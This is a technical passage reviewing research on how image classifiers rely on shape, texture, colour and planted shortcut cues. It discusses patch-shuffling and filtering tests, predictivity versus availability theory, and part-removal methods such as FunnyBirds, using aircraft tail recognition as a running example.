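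The effect of the icons is unknown. Burgert and colleagues used written category names in their own study but did not repeat the conflict test with those names.

### Weakening one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured instead how much accuracy survives when one cue is weak. They used three operations:

- Patch shuffling cuts the picture into a grid of squares and rearranges them at random. A 3 × 3 grid mainly disrupts global shape, the overall arrangement of the object. A 6 × 6 grid also breaks up local shape, the contours of its parts.
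- Bilateral filtering suppresses texture. It replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours and gives more weight to those that are close by and similar in colour. This smooths fine patterns such as fur but largely preserves strong edges, because pixels on opposite sides of an edge differ too much to blend.
- Greyscale conversion removes colour.

They applied these operations to 800 photographs, 50 for each of the same 16 categories, and tested 20 people and 12 models. Each person saw only one version of a photograph, for 200 milliseconds, and could answer "not clear". The results below are relative accuracies, meaning accuracy on the altered photographs divided by accuracy on the originals.

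| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture filter | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
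| DeiT | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The 6 × 6 shuffle reduced accuracy the most for people and for every model. With basic training, ResNet50 kept about four fifths of its accuracy when images lacked fine texture, but little more than a quarter after the shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, and that the conflict test may have partly measured this dependence because its textures contained local shapes.

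With no change to ResNet50's design, modern training, which used a longer schedule and more heavily altered pictures, raised its score after the 6 × 6 shuffle from 27.6% to 61.8%. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 also had modern training but scored below 25%. The last three models in the table are vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and can combine information from distant patches at every layer. The plain transformer, ViT, did about as well as the modern ResNet50, so the transformer design alone doesn't seem to make a model use shape more. CLIP came closest to people on average. It learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts, and the team suggests that this kind of training favours the meaning of a picture over its surface detail.

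The team repeated the analysis for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, using a ResNet50, because averages could hide a few unusual classes. Accuracy depended more on local shape than on texture in 88.0% of classes, and more on local shape than on colour in 94.2%. Texture mattered more than colour in 77.6%. Accuracy depended unusually little on local shape for classes such as corn, zebra, guacamole, stone wall and spider's web, most of which have a distinctive repeating pattern.

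The mean relative accuracy across the 1,000 classes was 24% after shuffling and 62% after texture filtering. Filtering therefore reduced accuracy by 38%, compared with about 20% for the basic ResNet50 on the 16 broad categories. One likely reason is that ImageNet has many similar classes, such as dog breeds, and telling these apart takes finer detail than telling a dog from a cat. The choice of photographs may also have contributed, because those in the 16-category test were mostly ones that a ResNet50 classified with high confidence. A test on broad categories may underestimate how much fine-grained recognition depends on texture.

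### How fair is the comparison between cues?

The operations are not equally strong. The team compared edges and fine detail before and after each one, on a scale where an unaltered picture scores 1. The 6 × 6 shuffle cut the shape score to 0.18, while bilateral filtering cut the texture score only to 0.52. Accuracy may therefore fall further after shuffling partly because shuffling removes more of its target feature. Gaussian blur lowers the texture score further than bilateral filtering does, to 0.35, but also removes more shape, leaving a score of 0.66. It gave broadly similar results in the team's tests on other datasets. This makes the ranking more credible, but there is no way to convert between units of shape and texture.

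Shuffling also adds something new to the picture, namely the straight seams between squares. To measure their effect, the team copied the seams of an 8 × 8 shuffle onto unshuffled photographs. The scores were:

| | Seams only | Full 8 × 8 shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, basic training | 54.0% | 6.9% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 55.4% | 34.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 91.1% | 34.7% |

The seams alone did little harm to ConvNeXtV2, so most of its loss came from the rearrangement. For the modern ResNet50, however, the seams alone produced about two thirds of the full loss. Some of that may still come from disrupted shape, since a seam across an object interrupts its contours.

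Modern training recipes often erase rectangles from pictures or paste in rectangles from other pictures. Burgert and colleagues say that the resemblance between these edits and shuffling may have affected their results. A network trained on pictures with such seams could score better on shuffled ones without making more use of global shape, which may explain part of the apparent benefit of modern training.

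The scoring rule had less effect on the results. The team counted a model's answer as correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 50%. When they required only that the right category score highest, the basic ResNet50's accuracy after the 6 × 6 shuffle rose from 27.6% to 36.1%, but shuffling still lowered accuracy more than texture filtering did.

### One network, two answers

An invented example shows how a network can prefer texture when the two cues conflict and still lose more accuracy without shape than without texture. Suppose the network adds the evidence from shape and texture to get a score for each class, and it classifies ten photographs of cats. The cat's shape adds 3 to the "cat" score in all ten. Its fur adds 4 in four close-ups but only 1 in six distant shots, where little fur is visible. The strongest competing class always scores 2.

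| Picture | "Cat" score | Best other score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close-up, unaltered | 3 + 4 = 7 | 2 | Cat |
| Distant shot, unaltered | 3 + 1 = 4 | 2 | Cat |
| Close-up without shape | 4 | 2 | Cat |
| Distant shot without shape | 1 | 2 | Wrong |
| Either picture without texture | 3 | 2 | Cat |
| Cat outline with clear elephant skin | 3 | 4 (elephant) | Elephant |

The network classifies all ten unaltered photographs correctly. Removing shape reduces its accuracy to 40%, while removing texture has no effect. In the conflict picture, clear elephant skin contributes as much as fur does in a close-up, so texture outweighs shape by 4 to 3. If every conflict picture is like this one, the network has a shape bias of 0%.

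The two tests disagree because they use texture at different strengths. The conflict test uses the strongest textures available, and Geirhos and colleagues kept only texture pictures that every network recognised. The suppression test uses texture as it appears in ordinary photographs, where it is often weak. A conflict test therefore helps predict how a model responds to a strong misleading texture, while a suppression test helps predict how it responds when an ordinary photograph loses a cue.

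Accuracy on images with the texture removed also understates how much the network uses texture, because the cues are redundant, as in the toy aircraft classifier. The network can classify the close-ups from fur alone, even though removing the fur changes none of its answers.

### Local contours and the whole outline

Shape includes both local shape, the form of a part, and configural shape, the way the parts fit together. *Learning Object Focused Attention* (2025) gives the example of a rabbit's ears, a local shape that may be enough to identify the animal. The distinction matters for diagnostic features because a forked tail or the tip of a tail cone is a local contour within a much larger outline.

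Baker and colleagues tested the two kinds of shape separately on AlexNet and VGG-19, using silhouettes that the networks had already classified correctly. In one version they scrambled the positions of the parts but kept many of the local edges. People's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. In the other they kept the overall shape and changed small details of the contour. People had no difficulty with these pictures, but the networks no longer classified them correctly. Both networks are now very old.

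Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, looked for the same effect using animal silhouettes altered less obviously than scrambled ones. *MindSet* (2024), a collection of psychological tests for neural networks, describes the "Frankenstein" version, in which the top half of the animal faces the opposite way from the bottom half, but the halves line up to form a single solid object. This keeps most of the local contours but disrupts their overall arrangement. People did much worse on these figures than on intact ones, while the networks did about equally well on both. Attempts to train the networks to use the whole arrangement failed.

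Measurements of a network's internal activations are consistent with these results. *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations between brains and deep networks* compared the distance between VGG-16's activations for two images that differ only in global shape (d_global) with the distance for two that differ only in local shape (d_local). The index is (d_global − d_local) ÷ (d_global + d_local), so a global distance of 2 and a local distance of 6 would give −0.5. It was slightly positive in the early layers and strongly negative in the later ones, where local differences produced larger distances. The index describes what the layers encode, but it doesn't show which differences change the final classification.

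The silhouette results for people are consistent with those of Burgert and colleagues, whose participants kept 96.5% of their accuracy after a 3 × 3 shuffle. A shuffled photograph keeps the texture and colour that a silhouette lacks. In a picture 224 pixels wide, each of the nine squares is also about 75 pixels across, large enough to hold a cat's whole face. The high score shows that people can manage without the overall arrangement when other cues remain, but they may still normally use it.

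Sensitivity to local contours is moderately encouraging for aircraft spotting, because the outline of a tail cone is a local contour. Features that depend on how parts are arranged, such as engines mounted near the tail instead of under the wings, may be harder for a classifier to use.

### Domains where texture defines the class

The importance of each cue also depends on the subject of the pictures. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet50 networks on 15 datasets, five each of everyday photographs, medical images and aerial or satellite images. Guessing is easier with fewer classes, so they corrected for chance:

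relative accuracy = (accuracy after suppression − chance) ÷ (original accuracy − chance)

For instance, if accuracy on a four-class task falls from 85% to 55%, the result is (55 − 25) ÷ (85 − 25), or 50%. On everyday photographs, shuffling reduced accuracy the most. The medical networks depended more on colour, except on chest X-rays, which have none. Of the three groups, the aerial and satellite networks depended most on texture, and they also depended on colour. Training history had some effect too. A network trained only on a dataset of 102 kinds of flower kept comparatively high accuracy even after heavy shuffling, probably because petals can often be recognised by colour and texture. None of the 15 datasets was about birds or aircraft, so a test of either would need its own measurements.

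Texture can itself be the diagnostic feature, in images such as those of tissue samples, textiles and ground surfaces. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in such domains in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*. They wrote each image as a sum of wave patterns, from gradual changes in brightness across the whole image (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). They then removed one band of frequencies at a time from the test images and recorded how much accuracy fell.

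The networks relied heavily on a few of the lowest frequencies, which the team attributes to background properties such as shading and camera effects. New networks trained and tested on pictures without these frequencies were more accurate. On colorectal tissue, for example, a ResNet-50 improved from 84% to 88%. Across the texture-based tasks, accuracy rose by up to 10% on ordinary test pictures and up to 40% on pictures with artificial fog. On the everyday objects of CIFAR-10, the gain was only 0.6%.

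A gain of this kind is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a loss would be, because accuracy can also fall when a researcher removes a legitimate cue. If a retrained network does better without the cue, the cue was keeping it from learning something more useful. However, the team rescaled the pictures after removing the low frequencies. This would have increased the contrast of the remaining detail and may have contributed to the gain by making that detail easier to learn. A control that amplified the fine detail without removing anything could separate the two effects.

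Shrinking the pictures from 224 to 56 pixels on a side made the problem worse, raising the share of accuracy on ground surfaces that depended on the lowest frequency from 28% to 47%. Among large pretrained models, DINOv3, which learned from images alone, performed well without the lowest frequencies, but CLIP's accuracy dropped sharply. CLIP had matched people most closely in the tests by Burgert and colleagues, so a human-like profile on everyday objects does not guarantee one on textures. Şirin and colleagues removed frequency bands rather than texture itself, so their percentages can't be compared directly with those from bilateral filtering.

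### A tail cone in a shuffled picture

These tests rank broad kinds of cue but cannot show whether a network uses a specific part. "Shape" includes both the general outline of an airliner and the form of its tail cone. A network could score 100% for shape bias on cats and elephants, lose most of its accuracy after shuffling, and still not use tail cones.

The operations can also misidentify the type of cue a small part provides. In a picture 224 pixels wide, each square of a 6 × 6 grid is about 37 pixels across. A tail cone ten pixels long fits inside one square, and a vertical cut will miss it about three times in four. The shuffle would then move the cone without changing its shape, so a network that relied only on the cone might still do well and appear not to need local shape. The texture filter used in the comparison with people averages over a window 12 pixels wide, wider than the cone.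 If the cone has little contrast with the sky, the filter could blur its tip, and any resulting errors would count as reliance on texture.

A cue conflict can also be between two parts of an object, as researchers have done with parts of ships, but this requires cutting the image along the part's boundary instead of along a grid.

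## Training on planted cues: why the coarser cue wins

Tests on a finished classifier can show that it relies on an outline or a background, but not how it learned to, because nobody knows how well each cue predicted the label in the training photographs. To study this, researchers plant a cue in the training pictures, choose how often it agrees with the label, train a network, and test it on pictures where the cue is missing or points to the wrong class. Researchers have also used planted ship hulls to check a way of measuring reliance against a known answer.

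In these experiments, networks often rely more on a cue that is easy to pick up than on a more reliable one. The easy cue is often the larger one, but networks can also rely more on a single pixel than on a whole object.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish two properties of a cue. Predictivity is how often the cue points to the correct class. Availability covers everything else that makes a network more likely to use the cue than its predictivity would justify, such as covering many pixels. To vary the two separately, they generated artificial data with two classes:

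1. For each example, draw one number for the shortcut cue and one for the core cue, which is the more reliable of the two. Each number comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +μ for one class and −μ for the other. Its sign is the cue's guess at the class, so a larger μ means higher predictivity: 1.04 gives 85%, 1.28 gives 90% and 2.33 gives 99%.
2. Multiply each number by a factor α, the amplification, and spread the result along a random direction in a list of 100 numbers. Add the two lists to get the network's input. A larger α makes a cue louder but no more informative.
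3. Train a network on 3,200 such inputs.

Some use of the shortcut is reasonable here, because an ideal classifier would also combine the two cues. The team therefore measured how far each network departed from the ideal. They tested it on 900 inputs that covered all combinations of the two cues. If p_s is the share of answers that match the shortcut's guess and p_c the share that match the core cue's guess, their measure amounts to:

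reliance = |2p_s − 1| − |2p_c − 1|

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the ideal classifier

For example, a network that matches the shortcut on 90% of the inputs and the core cue on 60% has a reliance of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the ideal classifier matches the shortcut on 70% and the core cue on 80%, its reliance is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the network's shortcut bias is 0.6 − (−0.2) = 0.8.

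When both cues were 90% predictive, the networks relied more on the one with the larger amplification. When the difference in amplification was large enough, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive, and one network had a bias of 0.53. Deeper networks were more biased. Linear networks, which only compute weighted sums, were relatively unbiased, but adding a single hidden layer that sets negative results to zero (ReLU) was enough to produce a bias.

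The team then turned the two numbers into pictures of a circle and a square. The circle's colour depended on the shortcut cue, and the square's on the core cue. The circle started at 400 pixels and was enlarged to as much as five times that size. A ResNet-18 relied too much on the circle, and more so as the circle grew. When the circle was four times its original size, the bias remained even when the circle was less predictive than the square.

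### Why nonlinear networks overuse the louder cue

Hermann and colleagues also derived the direction of the bias mathematically. They considered very wide networks with one hidden layer, for which a fixed formula (the neural tangent kernel) approximates the result of training. They calculated how the learned function would change if one cue became slightly stronger, ignoring changes in the function's overall size.

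In this analysis a linear network can learn only one pattern, a weighted sum of the cues. Making a cue louder changes how strongly the network expresses that pattern but not the pattern itself, so the network shows no preference for either cue. A ReLU network can learn two patterns, the weighted sum and a curved one, and making a cue louder changes their proportions. The derivation shows that the network is then more sensitive to cue 1 than to cue 2 when

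α₁μ₁ > α₂μ₂

The product αμ is half the distance between the average inputs of the two classes, measured along that cue. If the cues are equally predictive, the more amplified one always wins. If the shortcut is 85% predictive and the core cue 90%, the shortcut wins once its amplification is more than about 1.23 times the core cue's (1.28 ÷ 1.04).

The derivation assumes that examples of the same class differ little from each other, and it replaces the exact ReLU formula with a quadratic approximation. It predicts only which cue has the advantage, not how large the advantage is. The two cues' sensitivities first differ in the ninth derivative, so the difference is tiny for small changes in loudness. The large biases in the experiments may have other causes as well.

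### A cue can be small and still win

Availability depends on more than pixel count. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen made pictures of objects with one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on datasets in which two of these properties each predicted the label perfectly, then trained linear classifiers to predict each property from the network's activations.

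When colour and shape were redundant, AlexNet encoded colour almost perfectly, but shape was harder to read from some of its layers than from those of an untrained network. When shape and texture were redundant, the networks favoured shape, the opposite of what Geirhos and colleagues found for networks trained on ImageNet. All three properties covered the same object, so area cannot explain the order of preference (colour, then shape, then texture). That order matched how easily each property could be read from an untrained network. These results concern which features a network encodes, and its output may depend on those features in different proportions.

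If "available" just means that networks use a cue more than they should, availability can't explain why they do. Measuring how easily the cue can be read from an untrained network also helps with this problem, because the measurement can be used to predict the overuse before training.

Hermann and Lampinen also tested the effect of difficulty directly, using lists of 32 zeros and ones instead of pictures. A weighted sum of the digits could extract the easy feature. The hard one required an exclusive-or, which is true when two digits differ and can't be determined from either digit alone. In some cases the easy feature suppressed the hard one even though the easy one was less predictive. This is an example of simplicity bias, the tendency to learn simple rules over complex ones. One proposed reason is that far more settings of a network's weights produce simple functions than complex ones.

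Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, showed how small a winning cue can be. They enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs to 224 × 224 pixels and changed one of the 50,176 pixels in each. The position and colour of this pixel varied around values that depended on the class. They trained VGG-16 and ResNet-101, both of which had already learned ImageNet, and tested them in three ways:

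- With the pixel typical of the correct class, accuracy was nearly perfect.
- With the pixel typical of another class, accuracy was at or below chance. Scores below chance mean that the networks followed the pixel to the wrong class.
- With no added pixel, VGG-16 was close to chance and ResNet-101 did somewhat better.

VGG-16 came to rely on the pixel even after learning to classify the unaltered photographs with nearly 90% accuracy. After further training with the pixel, it scored 0% when the pixel matched another class and close to chance when there was no pixel. In another experiment, only three of the ten classes had a pixel. The network recognised the other seven by their ordinary appearance, again with nearly 90% accuracy, but did worse than chance on the three when the pixel was missing. It had probably learned that a picture without a pixel belonged to one of the other seven.

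The pixel has almost no area, but it is easy to extract because its position and colour vary much less than a cat's shape does across poses. Hermann and colleagues also found that networks prefer cues that need less processing. However, they varied how prominent a cue was and how much processing it needed in separate experiments, so we can't tell from their results how much extra area makes up for a more complicated shape.

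Malhotra and colleagues reduced the effect by replacing the network's first layer with fixed edge-detecting filters modelled on the visual cortex. The three tests then gave similar results, but accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures fell from about 95% to about 70%, possibly in part because the pictures had lost their colour. They add that the network would still use a planted cue instead of shape if the cue were large enough to pass through the filters.

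### Shortcuts in only some of the pictures

A natural shortcut rarely appears in every picture of a class. When Malhotra and colleagues added the pixel to 90% of the training pictures, VGG-16 scored about 70% on pictures without it, compared with about 90% for a network trained without such pixels. Even when only 70% of the training pictures had the pixel, accuracy did not fully recover. Weight decay, a standard technique that discourages overfitting by penalising large weights, made the problem worse.

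Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, trained networks to separate each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. They planted cues in only 30% of the training pictures, but a planted cue always matched the picture's class. They used two kinds of cue. The local one was a line of three pixels in the upper left corner, red for one class and blue for the other. The diffuse one was a faint noise pattern over the whole picture, different for each class. Both misled the networks, whose accuracy was very high when the cue matched the class and low when the cue came from the opposite class.

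To find the affected pictures, the team first trained a tiny network that could learn little except simple cues. It had a single layer of four filters before its output. When training the full network, they multiplied each picture's loss by one minus the probability that the tiny network gave to the correct class, so a picture that the tiny network classified correctly with 95% confidence got a weight of 0.05. This made the full network more accurate on pictures with a misleading cue and slightly less accurate on pictures with a helpful one.

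These weights identified which pictures contained a shortcut with 91.5% accuracy for the line and 90.4% for the noise. Weights from a full-sized network were 70.0% accurate, the same as calling every picture ordinary. But the tiny network cannot distinguish a shortcut from a diagnostic feature that is easy to learn, such as the third engine of an MD-11. Giving pictures with such a feature less weight could make the full network less likely to use it.

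### Network design and training settings

More recent experiments compare how susceptible different kinds of network are. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) added a white patch of 4 × 4 pixels to four collections of small pictures, including CIFAR-10, and put it in a different place for each class. They then measured how much accuracy dropped on test pictures without the patch, compared with those that had it. The drop was largest for vision transformers, smaller for fully connected networks and smallest for convolutional networks. It was also larger with longer training and with high learning rates, which make each training step bigger.

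The comparison includes only networks trained with the patch, so the ranking may partly reflect how well each type learns from small collections in general. Transformers usually need a lot of data. If a transformer would have recognised few objects even after training without the patch, it is likely to do poorly when the patch is removed. Training each type on unaltered pictures would show how much of the drop in accuracy is due to the patch.

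Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, extended the comparison to cues based on the brightness of a region, but did not report results for them separately. They also tested transformers without positional encodings, the values that indicate where each piece of the picture belongs. They write in the abstract that these transformers almost entirely ignored the objects, but in the results section that the transformers did nearly as well as convolutional networks. The second claim is more plausible, because the white patch looks the same for every class and only its position indicates the label.

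### A formal definition of shortcut bias

The measure that Hermann and colleagues use requires an ideal classifier for comparison. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, a preprint from May 2026, instead compares a classifier's answers on pairs of pictures. Suppose that tail shape always determines the class, and that we want to know whether outline is a shortcut relative to it. We need two kinds of pair:

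- The outlines differ but the tails match. Both pictures belong to the same class, so different answers are a mistake. Let d be the share of these pairs that get different answers.
- The outlines match but the tails differ. The pictures belong to different classes, so the same answer for both is a mistake. Let e be the share of these pairs that get the same answer.

In this case the definition reduces to:

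shortcut bias = (d + e) ÷ 2

A classifier that uses only the outline scores 1, and one that uses only the tail scores 0. If d is 30% and e is 20%, the bias is 0.25.

The definition makes the measurement precise only where the cues conflict. If all the test pictures with one type of tail also have the same type of outline, there are no pairs to compare. The preprint also proves that some shortcut exists whenever a classifier gets some answers right and others wrong. However, the "feature" in this proof is the classifier's own output, so the shortcut need not be a visible cue that a researcher could find. Even mistakes caused by blurred pictures would count.

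The preprint also uses red and green handwritten digits to examine how the balance between cues changes during training. The network had to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and colour agreed with the label 90% of the time. Colour accounted for 25.4% of the variation among the pictures and the digit group for 16.6%. The network learned colour first, but the digit later became dominant.

In the preprint's mathematical model, each training picture strengthens either a part of the network that handles the core feature or a part that handles the shortcut. The shortcut eventually takes over if each training step uses all the pictures, but the core feature takes over if each step uses a small random batch. These results depend on strong assumptions, including that the two parts already exist and are separate. In the digit experiment, small batches raised test accuracy only from 97.1% to 98.1%,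 on pictures in which colour was still a useful cue.

Small batches are not enough to prevent shortcuts. Hermann and colleagues used batches of 64 and Dagaev and colleagues used batches of 256, and their networks still learned shortcuts. The results on learning rates also fit the model poorly. A higher rate generally makes training noisier, which should favour the core feature, but Suhail and Sethi found more reliance on the patch, possibly because their patch always agreed with the label. The colour of the digits, by contrast, was wrong in a tenth of the pictures, and these exceptions favoured learning the digit.

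### A small tail against a large outline

Suppose an aircraft's tail shape determines its class in every training photograph, but the tail covers only 1% of the pixels. The aircraft's outline indicates the correct class in 90% of the photographs and covers 40% of the pixels. An ideal classifier would use only the tail, because the outline adds no information. To find out which cue a model would favour under the theory, we need α and μ for each.

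Hermann and colleagues treated the ratio of the areas as the ratio of the amplifications, which gives the outline an α of 40 and the tail an α of 1. A more cautious α for the outline is the square root of 40, about 6.3, because the length of a vector of equal numbers grows with the square root of the number of entries. The outline's μ is 1.28. The table uses a predictivity of 99% for the tail because two bell curves always overlap, so exactly 100% would need an infinite μ.

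| | Tail: α × μ | Outline: α × μ |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification equals area | 1 × 2.33 = 2.33 | 40 × 1.28 = 51 |
| Amplification equals square root of area | 1 × 2.33 = 2.33 | 6.3 × 1.28 = 8.1 |

The theory predicts that the outline wins in both cases. Even with the square root, the tail would need a μ above 8.1 to win, which means fewer than one error in a thousand trillion. At exactly 100%, the formula predicts that the tail wins, however small it is, but only because a perfect cue in this model puts the two classes infinitely far apart. A real tail can be perfectly reliable and still change very few pixels.

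The prediction holds only if the network is nonlinear and the two cues have similar contrast and are about equally easy to extract. The relevant area is the part of the picture that differs between the classes, which may be much smaller than the aircraft. For example, if the two outlines differ in only 2% of the pixels, the outline's product is 2.6 when amplification equals area, which favours the outline, but 1.8 when amplification equals the square root of area, which favours the tail.

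A network that favours the outline may still use the tail. The outline gives the wrong answer for one photograph in ten, and the network can correct those errors either by learning the tail or by memorising the exceptions. The most similar experiment with pictures, which used a circle and a square, doesn't show which would happen, because it tested area ratios only up to 5 and its more reliable cue was 90% predictive.

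### From planted cues to photographs

Hermann and colleagues came closer to natural photographs with Waterbirds, which combines photographs of birds with separate photographs of land or water. The task is to tell land birds from water birds. They kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and varied how often the background agreed with the label. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose steeply on pictures where background and label agreed and fell steeply where they conflicted. An ideal classifier's accuracy would have changed much less.

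They then made the backgrounds less available without changing how well they predicted the label, and trained at least 500 networks for each type of change:

- They varied the size of the bird from 5% to 95%.
- They divided the picture into a 3 × 3 grid with the bird in the centre, and removed between one and eight of the surrounding squares.
- They converted the background to greyscale.
- They removed fine detail from the background, in the extreme case keeping only patterns that repeat at most twice across the picture.
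- They added noise to the background, with an amplitude of up to 255, the full range of pixel values.

Enlarging the bird and weakening the background both made the networks more accurate on pictures in which bird and background conflicted. The effect of enlarging the bird is harder to interpret, because it makes the bird more available and also hides some of the background. The other changes alter only the background, so they are better evidence that the background's availability matters. The team saw similar effects when they trained only the last layer of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, though pretraining reduced the reliance on backgrounds.

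A second test used photographs of celebrities, with "attractive" as the label and smiling as the extra cue. The networks again relied on the extra cue more than its predictivity justified. But "attractive" has no defining visible feature, and smiles may have influenced the people who assigned the label, so it is unclear whether smiling is a shortcut.

Ordinary photographs are harder to analyse because nobody knows how predictive each cue is or what an ideal classifier would do. An aircraft's outline includes its length, its engines and the tail itself, so these cues do not vary independently. Some cues may also be hidden in some photographs. If the tail is visible in 80% of photographs and a classifier that relies on it has to guess between two classes in the rest, the classifier is right 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% of the time. The tail is then no more predictive than the outline in the example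 above, and even an ideal classifier would use the outline when the tail was hidden.

A network's earlier training also matters. The copyright tag on horse photographs was a natural counterpart to the coloured line of Dagaev and colleagues, but the neural network trained on ImageNet hardly used it. VGG-16 had also learned ImageNet, yet it came to rely on one pixel instead of shape. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra (2022) similarly found that the statistics of the new data drove what networks learned, even after training had given them a preference for shape, while people's existing biases strongly constrained what they learned.

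The same type of cue can also win in one dataset and lose in another. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, reports that networks trained on pictures with conflicting shape and texture learned to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture, although networks trained on ImageNet tend to rely on texture. A square losing to a larger circle therefore doesn't show that an aircraft's tail cone will lose to its outline. The cone is more likely to lose if the outlines differ in many pixels and the training photographs contain few exceptions.

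## Removing a part: does a "tail" score depend on the tail?

Experiments with planted cues show which cues networks tend to rely on, but not how much the output of a network trained on ordinary photographs depends on a particular part. A direct test is to hide the part and measure how much the output changes.

The size of the change means little on its own, because covering any piece of a picture can disturb a network. Researchers therefore repeat the test with an unrelated part and with a random region of the same size. Suppose that a network gives a photograph of a swallow a score of 0.90 for "forked tail", and that hiding different regions has these effects:

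| Hidden region | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Tail | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Wing | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Random region | 0.85 | 0.05 |

Hiding the wing causes nearly as large a drop as hiding the tail, so only 0.05 of the drop is specific to the tail. The tail seems to matter a lot when compared with the random region, but that comparison is weaker because the random region often covers mostly background.

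### Why a grey patch is not an absence

Every pixel in a photograph needs a value, so a tail can't be removed without putting something in its place. Researchers usually fill the region with black, grey, noise or a blur, and the network responds to the fill as it would to any other part of the picture. A grey rectangle, for example, has four straight edges and a flat interior, and nothing in ordinary training teaches a network to treat that pattern as missing information. The altered image is unlike those the network was trained on, so a changed prediction may reflect the rectangle more than the missing tail.

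Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* by blacking out 16 × 16 pixel squares in ImageNet photographs. As they blacked out more squares, a ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The predictions changed quickly even when the team hid the least relevant squares first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, most of the changed predictions had little to do with the original object. Filling the squares with something other than black led to similar conclusions.

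Artefacts like these can make a worthless explanation look good. The team used LIME, a method that ranks regions of a picture by switching them on and off, and then hid the top-ranked regions to see whether the ResNet-50's prediction changed. The prediction changed about as often when the regions were ranked at random. Someone who tested only LIME's ranking could have taken the changes as evidence that the ranking was correct.

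One remedy works only for vision transformers, because they process a picture as separate patches. Jain and colleagues left out the patches they wanted to hide, without putting any filling in their place. A small transformer kept most of its answers even when large parts of the picture were missing, and the answers that changed usually moved to a related class. LIME's ranking for this network also did clearly better than a random one.

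Another remedy is to black out random squares during training. This made the ResNet-50 much less likely to change its answer, but the retrained network may rely on different features from the original.

The mask's outline can also reveal the shape of the part it hides. A mask that follows the outline of a forked tail exactly leaves a forked hole. (Tongloy and Jomtarak found a similar leak in the positions of deleted pixels.) A plain circle or rectangle avoids this problem but usually covers some neighbouring parts too.

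### Birds built from removable parts

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) avoided having to fill the gap left by a removed part by rendering their birds from 3D models. To remove a tail, they render the same scene without it, and the background appears where the tail was. Their dataset has 50,000 training pictures and 500 test pictures of 50 invented species. Every bird has the same neutral body, to which they add one of 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 6 pairs of wings and 9 tails. They picked the 50 species at random from the 2,592 possible combinations.

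A bird without a tail would still be unusual for a network trained only on complete birds. The team therefore removed between zero and five parts at random from the birds in half of the training pictures. An incomplete bird may fit several species, so they counted every species with all the remaining parts as equally correct.

The importance of a part p in a picture x is then

importance of p = f(x) − f(x without p)

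where f is the network's score for the correct species, before conversion to a probability. If the score is 10 for the complete bird and 7 without the tail, the tail has an importance of 3. The team calls a part unimportant if removing it lowers the score by less than 5%. This cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, because adding the same number to every species' score would leave all predictions unchanged but alter what counts as 5%. The formula also ignores the other species. If removing the tail lowered all 50 scores by 3, the tail would seem important although the prediction stayed the same.

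Three standard networks recognised 98% to 100% of the complete birds, and they relied on the birds rather than the background. Removing a background object lowered the score by less than 5% in at least 99% of cases. With all five parts removed, the picture held no information that would allow better than random guessing. For one network, VGG16, the team used a heat-map method to select the important parts of each bird. Keeping only those parts preserved the network's answer in 99% of pictures, and removing them changed it in 97%.

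These results concern sets of parts, and Hesse and colleagues, who designed the removals to score explanation methods, do not report how important tails are on average. Even if they did, a low figure would be hard to interpret, because the tail is usually redundant. Only eight other possible birds share a given bird's beak, eyes, feet and wings. With 50 species picked at random from 2,592, the chance that none of the other 49 is among those eight is about 86%, so a perfect classifier could identify roughly 43 of the 50 species without the tail. Training on incomplete birds solves the problem of strange images, but it also trains networks to classify birds without any one part, which may reduce the reliance that the test is meant to measure.

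Removing parts is still a useful way to check heat maps. Hesse and colleagues ranked the parts of each bird by importance and compared this ranking with the one implied by a heat map. For the three standard networks, the average rank correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.58, depending on the method (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). The heat maps were better at identifying which parts mattered than at showing how much each mattered.

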